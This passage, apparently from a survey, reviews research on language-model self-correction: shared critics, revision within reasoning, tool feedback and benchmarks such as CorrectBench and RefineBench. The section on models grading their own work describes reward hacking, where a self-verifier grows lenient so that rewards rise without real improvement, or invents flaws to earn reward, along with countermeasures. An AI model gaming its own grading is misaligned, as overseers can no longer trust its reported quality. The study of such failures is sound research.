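The best way to test the effect of sharing weights would be to train a second copy of the same model as a critic, on the same data, and compare this two-model system with the single model. None of these four methods was tested this way, but two of the papers compare a shared critic with existing separate models.

Xu and colleagues compared their shared model with seven process reward models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, which are trained to score individual reasoning steps. All of them judged solutions written by the shared model, and GPT-5-mini supplied the reference labels. The score combines the share of right steps accepted with the share of wrong steps rejected. The shared model averaged 67.4%. The best separate model, with 7 billion parameters, averaged 65.9%, even though Xu and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave it the highest score on each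 problem set.

The shared model had an advantage because it had trained on its own solutions and the others had not. It also divides its reasoning into much smaller steps than those most of the separate models were trained on. The comparison shows that a small model can judge its own steps about as well as larger off-the-shelf critics can, but it provides little evidence about how a separate critic trained for the same generator would perform.

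Lin and colleagues kept their trained generator and changed only the critic. The table gives success rates in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop.

| Critic | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5% | 76.0% |
| The same 8B model | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 95.0% | 79.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.5% | 80.0% |

The shared critic did about as well as the larger models while writing much shorter comments, which averaged 57 tokens in ALFWorld, compared with 922 for gpt-oss-20b and 527 for Qwen3-32B. But neither larger model had been trained as a critic for this generator. During training, only failed attempts received a critique. If the test followed the same rule, it used oracle feedback to decide which attempts to critique.

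Xi and colleagues came closest to a controlled comparison. They trained a separate critic and SCoRe on the same data, and the critic, paired with a frozen generator, beat SCoRe by less than two points.

### Revision inside one long answer

The first answer a user sees from a reasoning model may be one the model has already corrected. These models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and in it they may recheck a step, abandon an approach or recalculate a result. Xu and colleagues note that this behaviour can emerge when developers reward only the final answer. DeepSeek-R1 learned to break off its reasoning with words such as "wait" without any training on critiques.

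Reasoning models may correct themselves less often than the length of their reasoning suggests. *First Try Matters* (2025) compares the first answer models reach in their reasoning with their final answer. Depending on the test, the text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. Most of that text confirmed the first answer. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where checking might have been more useful.

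These figures leave out anything the model corrected before it first reached an answer, so they understate the total value of revision inside the reasoning. But they help explain why an outside loop often adds little. A reasoning model that has just confirmed its answer several times is unlikely to improve it when prompted to look again. In Wan and colleagues' tests, Self-Refine made both reasoning models less accurate.

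Developers can also train this kind of recovery directly. In *Reflective Recovery*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) took solutions that had ended in a wrong answer, cut them off halfway and had the model continue each one five times. They kept the continuations that reached the right answer and trained the model on those, without training it to repeat the first half. The method needed an answer key but no critic or critique.

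They compared training on recoveries with training on the same number of ordinary correct solutions. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 30.0% to 37.5% with recoveries and to 34.7% with ordinary solutions. For a 14-billion-parameter model, it rose from 40.0% to 45.3% with recoveries and to 43.3% with ordinary solutions. Recovery training also did slightly better on programming, although all the training problems were mathematical.

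The advantage may come only partly from learning to recover. Some solutions probably went wrong only in the second half, so the model was continuing from a correct first half. Every recovery also came from a problem the model had failed at least once, so the recoveries probably covered harder problems than the ordinary solutions did.

### When a model grades its own work

The main objection to a shared model is that it may learn to approve whatever it writes. The risk is greatest when the model's own assessment serves as its reward. The model can then raise the reward by writing better answers or by grading them more leniently, and because it uses the same weights for both, training that changes its answers also changes how it grades them.

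*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) reports this failure in a model that checks its own answers against a list of requirements. The shared verifier became more permissive towards the model's own answers, so rewards rose although the answers did not improve. To counter this, the model also trains as a verifier, on examples with reliable labels and on its own recent answers. It votes several times on each requirement, and a penalty discourages it from approving everything. With these safeguards, the score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 73.89% to 75.56%. The gain is small for so many safeguards, and the reliable labels have to come from somewhere other than the model's current judgement.

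SCoRe, SCOP, ICRL and Stepwise Think-Critique avoid the worst of this bias because their rewards come from answer keys or from the environment, so a model gains nothing by approving a wrong answer. Xu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made their model less lenient. After learning from examples, it rejected 4% of its final answers when 27% were wrong. After reinforcement learning, it rejected 21% when 29% were wrong. It still missed more than half of its errors, so the external reward only reduced the bias. When they added the model's own step scores as an extra reward, accuracy on a single attempt rose by 1.2 points, but the chance of at least one right answer in eight attempts fell by 0.5 points.

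Mathematical proofs are harder, because there is no answer key to check them against. In DeepSeekMath-V2, Shao and colleagues found that their generator tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when a separate verifier could easily find flaws. So they kept the verifier as the judge during training and taught the generator to grade proofs the same way.

The verifier's reward was 1 minus the distance between its score for a proof and an expert's, where each score was 0, 0.5 or 1. A verifier could therefore earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score, even if it invented the flaws it reported. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues trained another model, a meta-verifier, to check whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score. Adding its ratings to the reward raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses, as rated by the meta-verifier itself, from 0.85 to 0.96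 without making the verifier's scores less accurate.

The generator then had to write a proof followed by a review of it. Its reward, provided it used the right format, was

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own grade × quality of its review)

The table shows what the generator could earn if its review received full marks for quality.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own grade | Reward |
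|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The model always receives a higher reward for admitting a flaw than for hiding it, but it receives a far higher reward for a correct proof than for an honest review of a bad one. Its best strategy is to find and fix flaws before finishing.

In each round of training, Shao and colleagues first improved the verifier and then trained a copy of it to write proofs. From the second round, the verifier started from a model that could both verify and write proofs. But they trained the two in turn, so while the generator was learning, it could not make the verifier judge its proofs more leniently.

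For the hardest problems, the final generator wrote 64 proofs, reviewed each one 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 reviews. It solved five of the six problems from IMO 2025 and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Human experts assessed these proofs, so the results don't depend on the model's own grading. On problems it failed to solve completely, the generator usually identified the real flaws in its proofs.

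DeepSeekMath-V2 is strong evidence that a system can work without a separate critic after training, but weaker evidence that training requires one, because Shao and colleagues don't report a version trained without the separate verifier. They also reduced the need for human judgement as training went on. In the last two rounds, the verifier reviewed each new proof many times, and further checks confirmed or rejected the flaws it reported. A proof received a low score if enough reviews with confirmed flaws supported that score, and full marks if no review found a genuine flaw. These labels replaced the experts' scores entirely, and in spot checks they agreed well with expert judgement.

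## The case that outside information matters more than a trained critic

Most of the training methods described so far use a source that can already distinguish good answers from bad, such as an answer key, a set of tests or a panel of experts. Some researchers prefer to use such a source in the refinement loop itself. They think that revision helps when the loop receives information the generator lacked, and that who writes the critique matters much less.

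A proof checker is a clear example of outside information. *OProver* (2026) describes a system that writes proofs in Lean and passes the checker's error messages back to the model unedited. A typical message reports that the proof supplied one type of object where Lean expected a real number. A careful reader could have found this error, but the model missed it when writing the proof, and Lean always detects errors of this kind.

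### The experiments of 2023

This position draws heavily on the negative results of Huang and colleagues. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 on GSM8K and CommonSenseQA. They also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, without giving them any source text. Each model answered, reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds.

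| Benchmark | First answer | Revised with the answer key | One round without the key | Two rounds without the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |

GPT-4 was tested on only 200 questions from each of the first two sets and 100 from HotpotQA, so some of these changes reflect only a handful of questions. But GPT-3.5 showed the same pattern on the full GSM8K and CommonSenseQA sets. On GSM8K, Llama 2's accuracy fell the most, from 62.0% to 36.5%, while GPT-4-Turbo's fell by only 1.5 points. Huang and colleagues tried three wordings of the review prompt on these two models, and none raised accuracy above that of the first answers.

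They concluded that the models could not judge their own reasoning. A request to look for problems gives the model no new information about the question and may push it towards a different answer. Switching is easy on CommonSenseQA because the wrong options often sound relevant.

They also tested a debate, in which three copies of GPT-3.5 answer a question, read each other's answers and revise. On GSM8K, a single answer was right 76.7% of the time. One round of debate, which takes six answers, reached 83.2%, but a majority vote over six independent answers reached 85.3%. A second round brought the total to nine answers and left the debate at 83.0%, while a vote over nine reached 88.2%. The debate's gain therefore came from having several answers to choose from, and voting was a better way to use them than criticism. They did not compare voting with a single model revising its own work, but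 those revisions had already scored lower than the model's first answers.

### What a fair test requires

The survey by Kamoi and colleagues reached three conclusions about the work published up to 2024:

- No study had reliably shown a model improving its answers on general tasks with feedback from prompting alone.
- Revision works well when reliable outside feedback is available, as it is for code that a program can run.
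- Fine-tuning can teach models to correct answers when there is a lot of training data. Many of the supervised methods used more than 100,000 examples of feedback.

They made an exception to the first conclusion for tasks where checking is much easier than answering. For example, a model asked to name politicians born in New York can check each name separately.

Kamoi and colleagues found that many of the positive results they reviewed came from tests that could not support the claim being made. They therefore separated three claims and set out what is needed to support each one.

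| Claim | What the loop may use | What the first answers must be | What to compare with |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model can correct itself unaided | Nothing from outside | The best the model can give | The first answers |
| A model can correct itself with outside information | Tools, documents or training, but no answer key | The best possible with the same information | The first answers |
| Revision beats other methods | Anything available in real use | Any | Strong alternatives at similar cost, such as a majority vote |

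The requirement about first answers rules out many tests. A search engine could help a model write its first answer, so a test that provides one only for the critique exaggerates the value of revising. A code interpreter is fairer, because it has nothing to run until the model has written a program. Prompts can have the same flaw as the search engine test. When Huang and colleagues reran the constrained-writing task with a fuller first prompt, the loop's gain disappeared. For trained systems, a fair test requires fine-tuning the generator as thoroughly as the corrector, which Welleck and colleagues did not do.

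Kamoi and colleagues also accept gains from a separate critic only as evidence for the third claim in the table, because improving with another model's criticism does not show that the generator can correct itself. The third claim requires a comparison using a similar amount of compute, which several of the trained critics described earlier never had.

### One prompted model with tools

Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *CRITIC*, built a loop that adds outside information without training anything:

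1. The model answers the question.
2. It sends a query or a program to a tool and reads the result.
3. It writes a critique based on the result, and the loop ends if the critique finds nothing wrong.
4. Otherwise it rewrites the answer and returns to step 2.

The tool depends on the task. For factual questions it is a Google search, which returns at most 400 characters from the top page. For maths it is a Python interpreter, and for continuing a text without toxic content it is Perspective, an automatic toxicity rater.

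To see how much the tools mattered, Gou and colleagues reran the loop without them. The model had to make up its own evidence for factual questions and do its own scoring for toxicity. The table gives results for ChatGPT, and each of the first two rows is an average over three sets of questions.

| Task | Measure | First answer | Loop without the tool | Loop with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | Word overlap with the reference answer | 62.1 | 64.4 | 69.8 |
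| Maths by writing programs | Problems solved | 76.5% | 82.0% | 83.5% |
| Continuing a text | Chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic | 19.2% | 22.3% | 4.0% |

Search clearly helped with facts. Without it, the loop did about as well as a majority vote over ten answers, which scored 64.6. Kamoi and colleagues' objection applies here, since the generator could have searched too. Gou and colleagues partly answered it by starting from a method that searches while it writes its first answer. The loop raised that method's average from 61.6 to 68.0. However, those first answers were clearly not the best possible, because on one of the three sets they scored more than nine points below answers written from memory.

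The maths results fit the position less well. ChatGPT gained 7.0 points with the interpreter and 5.5 without it, so most of the benefit came from rereading the program. An older model, text-davinci-003, depended more on the interpreter. On GSM8K it gained 2.1 points with the interpreter and lost 1.8 without it.

The drop in toxicity is the largest effect but the least informative, because the rater that supplied the feedback also graded the final text, and the loop stopped once the score fell below 10%. This setup is close to oracle feedback, although a developer could run the same rater in real use. The result shows that a model can improve its score from a rater when it receives that rater's scores as feedback.

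### CorrectBench

Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* Their benchmark, CorrectBench, tests published correction methods on a range of models, using about 100 questions from each of several test sets. The changes below are averages over the six sets of reasoning and knowledge questions, calculated from their results.

| Method | Outside information | Average change from the first answer |
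|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | No | +8.0 points |
| CoVe, which writes and answers its own checking questions | No | +6.6 |
| RCI, a simple review-and-improve prompt | No | +0.5 |
| Reflexion with its tools removed | No | −11.4 |
| RARR, which searches for evidence | Yes | +6.5 |
| Reflexion with tools | Yes | +5.7 |
| RATT, which retrieves facts as it reasons | Yes | +3.5 |

Tie and colleagues conclude that methods with outside information generally gain more. That conclusion depends almost entirely on the version of Reflexion without tools. Without it, the intrinsic methods gain 5.0 points on average and those with outside information gain 5.3. CRITIC has results on only two of the six sets, gaining 1.8 points on CommonSenseQA and losing 9.0 on GSM8K.

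Comparing Reflexion with and without tools is the closest the benchmark comes to a controlled test, and the two versions differ by 17 points. But Reflexion is designed around outside feedback, so removing the tools breaks the method and makes it a poor stand-in for a good prompted loop.

The gains may also overstate how much the reasoning improved. The largest are on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, where Self-Refine added 22 points to an average first score of 18.6%. GPQA normally offers four options, so guessing would score about 25%. A first score below that suggests a problem with the prompt or the answer format, which a second attempt could fix without better reasoning.

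Tie and colleagues also tested both methods with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three of the harder sets. CoVe corrected 40.8% of wrong answers and made 7.5% of right ones wrong. For RARR, which uses search, the figures were 47.1% and 4.5%. Search therefore helped somewhat, though the two methods also differ in their prompts.

CorrectBench provides little evidence about the effects of training. It includes four models fine-tuned to correct themselves, from three model families, but compares them all with the same baseline.

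### Evidence that models can manage without

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, dispute the negative results. They blame Huang and colleagues' use of prompts that presume a mistake and a temperature above zero, which makes a model choose its words partly at random.

In one example, GPT-3.5 correctly answers "a field" when asked where you would find a snake in tall grass. Told to "find problems" with this answer, it responds that snakes live in other places too and changes its answer to a tropical forest. When told instead to verify whether the response is the most appropriate one, it keeps its original answer.

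Liu and colleagues compared the two kinds of prompt at temperature zero. The table gives their averages over the test sets.

| Model | First answer | Huang and colleagues' prompts | Neutral prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.8% | 69.1% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 89.1% | 80.5% | 89.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 55.2% | 56.0% | 56.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8% | 62.1% | 74.8% |

The neutral prompts prevented the large losses, so the wording probably caused much of the damage in the earlier experiments. But the gains are about one point or less, and Liu and colleagues did not compare them with a majority vote. In Huang and colleagues' test, a vote over three answers added almost six points on GSM8K.

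Temperature explains less, because Huang and colleagues had already set it to zero for GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2, and both models still lost accuracy. They also tried a fairly neutral prompt on GPT-4-Turbo, asking it to verify its answer and explain, and accuracy on GSM8K fell by half a point. Despite their opposite titles, the two papers roughly agree that a careful prompt changed that model's accuracy very little in either direction.

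Liu and colleagues found bigger gains with Qwen 2.5. Revision with neutral prompts raised the 14B model's accuracy from 73.7% to 85.4% and the 7B model's from 81.6% to 85.9%. But the 14B model's first answers were less accurate than the 3B model's, which scored 80.6%. A larger model of the same family should not start lower, so revision may have been correcting poor first answers of the kind that Kamoi and colleagues' criteria exclude.

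Newer models give better support to the claim that a model can correct itself without outside feedback. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports clear gains, particularly on puzzles whose solutions are easy to check. Zhang's 2026 study also found intrinsic gains in some open models. Kamoi and colleagues' first conclusion was a fair reading of the evidence in 2024, but it no longer holds as a general rule.

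If these loops add no information, they may help by giving the model more reasoning to draw on before it commits to an answer, as Liu and colleagues suggest. GPT-3.5 scored 75.35% on CommonSenseQA when it answered without explaining itself. When it then gave reasons during its review, its accuracy rose to 75.92%, the same as when it reasoned before its first answer. The gain is only about seven questions, but it fits the idea that a second pass can make up for reasoning the model skipped the first time.

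### Having information and using it

The cleanest way to test the value of information is to keep the corrector the same and change only what it receives. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in 2,000 answers. One error changed an instruction to delete inactive accounts from a database so that it deleted every account. A model then tried to improve each answer, with or without a simulated user's comment about the error.

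Gemini 3 Flash, a strong recent model, fixed 86.3% of the errors without the comment and 95.6% with it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 42.7% without it and 77.9% with it. The stronger model needed the comment less, as expected for errors that a good reader can spot. The comments were also better than most real ones, because the model that planted the errors wrote them.

On complaints from real conversations, Gemini's rate rose from 70% to 89% and Qwen's from 26% to 53%. These figures are less reliable because the automatic judge often disagreed with human annotators about whether a real complaint had been resolved. Still, Gemini gained twice as much from real comments as from simulated ones, perhaps because real complaints often concern something the user wanted but had not made clear.

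Proof checkers give similar evidence. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025) reports that a specialist prover did significantly worse at revising its proofs without Lean's error messages. With the messages, the prover solved 92.7% of a standard test set using 32 attempts per problem and up to five revisions of each attempt. Without revision, it needed 8,192 attempts per problem to reach 92.2%.

It is less certain that the content of such feedback always matters, since a corrector might benefit just from being told to try again. Some researchers test this with placebos, replacing the real message with an irrelevant one. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026) reviews these studies and finds that they disagree. Even the studies that found a benefit from real messages did not show that repairing an answer works better than generating a new one.

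Models can also fail to use good information. In *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a model received feedback after every wrong answer, for up to ten attempts. The feedback came in three forms:

- a bare statement that the answer was wrong
- an explanation by the same model, which could see the correct answer and, where available, the full solution
- an explanation by GPT-4.1 mini, which could see the same material

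A filter hid the final answer if an explanation revealed it. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, Llama 4 Maverick finished with 14 correct answers when given bare verdicts and 22 when given GPT-4.1 mini's explanations. Some of that difference arises because explanations contain more information than verdicts. Comparing the two kinds of explanation is a better test, because both writers had the same material. GPT-4.1 mini's explanations generally led to higher accuracy, which counts against the claim that it hardly matters who writes the critique.

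None of the models reached the accuracy they would have had if they had acted on all the feedback. On AIME, even the best remained 15 to 25 points short. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, the strongest model tested, most of the remaining errors came from failing to follow clear, correct feedback.

Training can close part of this gap. Wang and colleagues found Lean's error messages almost useless to their small repair model until they trained it to use them.

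### Whether a trained critic counts as outside information

A trained critic has no information about the present case beyond the question and draft, which the generator also has. But the critic's training used thousands of answer keys or test results, which the generator's training may not have. Huang and colleagues therefore count trained verifiers as a source of external feedback, and Kamoi and colleagues write that small fine-tuned critics can be viewed as external tools.

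Counting training as outside information is a reasonable account of where the critic's ability came from, but it makes the dispute impossible to settle, because every success of a trained critic then becomes evidence for outside information. To compare the two, it is better to limit the term to information about the present case, such as a test result for the program or a search result for the claim being checked.

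A theorem in *Odds Law* (2026) helps to show what each can contribute. Let C stand for whether an answer is correct and Z for all the evidence the system can observe. Then

I(C; verdict) ≤ I(C; Z)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A verdict cannot reveal more about correctness than the evidence behind it, and rereading the same evidence does not raise the limit.

How much this limit matters depends on the task. In a well-posed maths problem, the question already determines which answers are right, so the limit is as high as it could be. The critic is then limited by its ability to work out what the evidence implies, which training can improve. For example, after training, Xie and colleagues' programming critic did as well from the code alone as the untrained model had done with the test results. At least on that benchmark, what the critic had learned from past tests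 made up for not seeing the current ones.

Toxicity is a similar case. Gou and colleagues consulted the toxicity rater in every round. Welleck and colleagues used the same rater to train their corrector, which then revised text without consulting it and still made GPT-3 Instruct's output much less toxic. The rater's scoring followed patterns general enough for a small model to learn in advance.

Training cannot enable a critic to determine the right answer when the available evidence leaves it open. A critic cannot learn in advance what a company announced this morning or which of two readings of a request the user had in mind. It might learn that such claims are often wrong and flag them for checking, but correcting them would still require a search or a question to the user.

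The same limit affects how developers train critics, because some use a judge model to decide whether a revision is better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at cases where Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem only when it saw the user's comment. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared the revisions made with and without the comment, but did not see the comment itself. It preferred the revision that fixed the problem in only 54.6% of the cases with planted errors and 34% of those from real conversations. A critic rewarded by such a judge could learn to recommend changes that look like improvements but leave the user's complaint unresolved.

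## Whether a model can find its own mistakes

A refinement loop can fail because the model doesn't find its mistake, or because it finds the mistake but cannot fix it. A model that can fix mistakes only after someone points them out needs a better critic, and a separately trained corrector wouldn't help it much. Madaan and colleagues attributed most of the Self-Refine failures they reviewed to the critique, but they reviewed only 35 cases. Other researchers have directly tested how well models find mistakes and how well they fix them.

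### Finding and fixing as separate skills

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words and keeping track of objects as people swap them. For four of the five kinds, human annotators marked the first step with a logical mistake, if there was one. The annotators had no special expertise but agreed almost perfectly with one another.

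Five models then looked for the same mistakes. GPT-4 did best, but it named the right step, or correctly reported that there was no mistake, in only 52.9% of cases. PaLM 2, which was checking its own work, did so in 24.7%. Asking about each step separately generally caught more mistakes than asking about the whole solution at once, but it produced more false alarms.

Tyen and colleagues tested whether PaLM 2 could fix its mistake when given the mistake's location. A program removed the faulty step and everything after it, then PaLM 2 wrote a different step and finished the solution. For comparison, they also restarted solutions from a random step.

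| Puzzle | GPT-4's accuracy at locating mistakes | Wrong answers fixed, true location | Wrong answers fixed, random location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 44.3% | 23.5% | 11.8% |
| Tracking swapped objects | 65.3% | 43.9% | 20.4% |
| Logical deduction | 67.7% | 36.9% | 21.6% |
| Arithmetic | 42.7% | 18.0% | 10.6% |
| Matching brackets | 44.3% | 18.1% | 5.2% |

PaLM 2 repaired 1.7 to 3.5 times as many wrong answers when given the true location of the mistake as when given a random location, so finding the mistake was a bottleneck. But even with the true location, it left more than half of its wrong answers wrong on every puzzle, perhaps because it made a new mistake later in the solution. The claim that models "can correct" their errors is therefore too strong. PaLM 2 also never saw the faulty step when it tried again, so the experiment shows the value of knowing where to restart rather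 than an ability to repair a mistake after reading a critique.

Tyen and colleagues also trained a smaller version of PaLM 2 to locate mistakes, testing it each time on a puzzle left out of its training. It beat the large, prompted PaLM 2 on four of the five puzzles, by 4 to 23 points. But its accuracy ranged from 6% to 38%, below the level of about 60% to 70% at which their simulations suggested restarting does more good than harm. GPT-4, prompted to check each step, was more accurate than the trained model on all five puzzles.

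*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that later models still struggled to locate the first error in a maths solution, even when they had a correct solution to compare it with.

### Telling a model what it missed

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on longer tasks. Its 1,000 problems cover 11 fields, including maths, law and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no requirements. GPT-4.1 marks every answer against the checklist, and an answer passes only if it meets every requirement.

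Each model had up to five turns, including its first answer. In unaided refinement, it received no feedback and decided whether to revise again or stop. In guided refinement, feedback after each turn identified the requirements its answer had failed. The table gives pass rates for six of the models.

| Model | First answer | Fifth turn, unaided | Fifth turn, guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
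| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.7% | 4.6% | 69.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |

No model gained more than 2.6 points unaided. Lee and colleagues conclude that the larger models can refine an answer but cannot identify what needs fixing.

Guided refinement uses oracle feedback, because the guidance came from the same checklist that determined the score. Language models had written most of the checklists from reference answers, so a hint can contain information that isn't in the question. Part of the gap between the last two columns therefore reflects grading requirements that the model could not have discovered by rereading.

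Lee and colleagues ran another test that supports this reading, in which they showed Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama-3.1-70B the whole checklist without telling them which requirements they had failed. Gemini's pass rate rose from 29.5% to 70.7% on the first revision and eventually reached 75.8%, while Llama's rose to 48.2%. Given the criteria, both models could find many of their own shortcomings. Gemini might have scored about as well if the checklist had been in the original prompt, but Lee and colleagues don't report that comparison. In Huang and colleagues' constrained-writing test, putting the missing requirement in the first prompt removed the benefit of the revision loop.

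When models received feedback on only half of the requirements, they addressed those but still struggled with the rest. Being told about some faults did not lead them to look properly for others.

All-or-nothing marking may hide some unaided progress, because an answer that goes from meeting six of ten requirements to meeting nine still fails. Claude Opus 4.1 did gain 7.8 points unaided on the law problems, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0, although both improved little in maths. The set has about 140 law problems, so Claude's gain amounts to roughly 11 answers.

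Some models also did little checking for mistakes. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning became about 70% shorter after the first turn and mostly confirmed that the earlier answer was consistent. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher when allowed to reason for longer, but further turns still added little.

The newest models tested date from 2025, so the unaided scores may well understate what models can do at the end of 2026. The problem with the hints would remain for any model tested.

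### Answers that are easy to check

Stav and colleagues found much larger unaided gains on SAT, a type of logic puzzle in which the model must choose true or false for each variable so that every clause in a formula holds. Suppose the clauses are "A or B", "not A or C" and "not B or not C". Setting all three variables to true breaks the last clause, and changing B to false fixes it. Finding a solution can be very hard when there are many variables, but checking one only requires going through the clauses.

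Stav and colleagues gave five models one round of revision with no outside feedback. The table compares results on SAT with results on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems. The recovery and harm rates are calculated from their reported shares of all problems.

| Model | SAT, before and after | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Humanity's Last Exam, before and after | Recovery rate | Harm rate |
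|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 50% | 6% | 9.5% → 12.5% | 10% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 74% | 0% | 11.0% → 13.5% | 12% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 68% | 1% | 13.5% → 20.0% | 17% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 58% | 1% | 16.5% → 23.5% | 19% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 100% | 0% | 34.2% → 35.4% | 16% | 27% |

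The SAT results are good evidence that the models could tell which of their answers were wrong, because revision repaired many wrong answers and did very little harm. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with solving each problem again, and a second attempt could explain many of the repairs. DeepSeek V3.1 solved 79% of the puzzles the first time, so it would probably solve some of the others on another try. But if it had solved every puzzle again without checking its first answer, it would also have lost some of its right answers, and it lost almost none.

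The results on Humanity's Last Exam give no evidence that the models could find their own mistakes. Four of the five models changed more than half of their right answers to wrong ones, and accuracy rose only because they had so few right answers to lose. Guessing again would have had roughly the same effect. Only the gains for DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite were statistically significant.

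Results on the other tasks fell in between. All five models improved by 1.4 to 11.7 points on open-ended questions from BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks. On its multiple-choice questions, two models improved significantly and two did slightly worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 also got worse at Codenames, a word-association game, where it replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns.

The prompts may explain part of the difference between tasks, because the model went straight to a revised answer for SAT but wrote a critique first for BBEH and Humanity's Last Exam. A comparison within BBEH avoids this problem. Stav and colleagues had two other models rate how easy it was to check answers in each BBEH task, and the tasks rated easier to check tended to show larger gains (a rank correlation of 0.65).

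Models may find their own mistakes most reliably on tasks where developers least need them to. For example, a short program can check a SAT solution almost instantly and never rejects a correct one.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A model can correct more of its mistakes by changing its answers more often, without getting better at spotting which ones are wrong. In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues therefore measure both confidence, the share of right answers the model keeps (1 minus the harm rate), and critique, the share of wrong answers it corrects (the recovery rate).

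They gave Llama-3-8B three different prompts for its second attempt. The figures are averages over GSM8K, BoolQ and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

| Second prompt | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the question again | 90.9% | 29.3% |
| Encourages confidence | 96.2% | 14.6% |
| Asks for errors | 67.8% | 48.7% |

The prompt's wording mostly changed how readily the model switched answers. On GSM8K, where its first answers were 71.0% accurate, repeating the question raised accuracy to 78.1%. At the rates reported for that test, asking the model to find errors would have lowered accuracy to about 69%, even though the model corrected more mistakes.

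Training could improve a model's ability both to correct wrong answers and to keep right ones, but only with the right mix of examples. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2 to revise its answers to the yes-or-no questions in BoolQ. When every example started from a wrong answer, the model learned to reverse nearly every answer, correcting 98.9% of its wrong ones but keeping only 1.3% of its right ones. Examples that all started from right answers had the opposite effect. After training on a mixture of both kinds, revision raised the model's accuracy from 62.4% to 74.0%, compared with a rise from 63.6% to 63.8% for a model with ordinary training. This is further evidence that a single model can learn some of the judgement that supporters of trained critics want from a second model.

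Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-[In]Correct*, found a significant benefit from letting a model choose among its own answers in only two of more than 50 comparisons. They had 14 models write four answers to each question and then choose the best, a task that might be easier for a model than judging one answer alone. They compared this choice with picking one of the four at random, using tests of maths, general knowledge, truthfulness and following instructions. On GSM8K, GPT-4-Turbo's choices raised accuracy from 93.6% to 94.3%, while Llama-2-70B-Chat's lowered it from 42.5% to 36.6%.

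These small differences don't prove that the models couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones, because choosing cannot help when all four answers are right or all four are wrong. Jiang and colleagues made the task easier by replacing wrong answers with obviously unsuitable ones, such as the answer to a different question. The models then did better, and on general knowledge their choices were much more accurate than random picks. So they could reject an absurd answer but had trouble rejecting the plausible mistakes they tended to make.

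The same weakness appeared on tasks without a single right answer. Jiang and colleagues repeated five of the Self-Refine experiments and asked each model to compare its own revisions with the earlier versions. The models preferred the revisions 46.5% to 58.7% of the time, depending on the task. When the task was to use a list of required words, revisions often lengthened the text without addressing the feedback.

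### A test of 29 models

Zhang's study provides the broadest set of results on unaided revision. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, a set of questions about inferring causes from correlations.

On BoolQ, 12 of the 20 losses were under one point, but no model gained more than 1.7 points, so there was little benefit to offset the risk. The largest drop, from 91.4% to 30.5% for Devstral 2, probably came more from the format of its answers than from its judgement. Its final score was well below the 50% or so that random answers to yes-or-no questions would get, and Zhang counts unreadable answers as wrong.

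Zhang tried five differently worded revision prompts with 11 of the models on BoolQ, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request to double-check caused the smallest drop, and prompts that pushed the model to switch answers caused larger ones.

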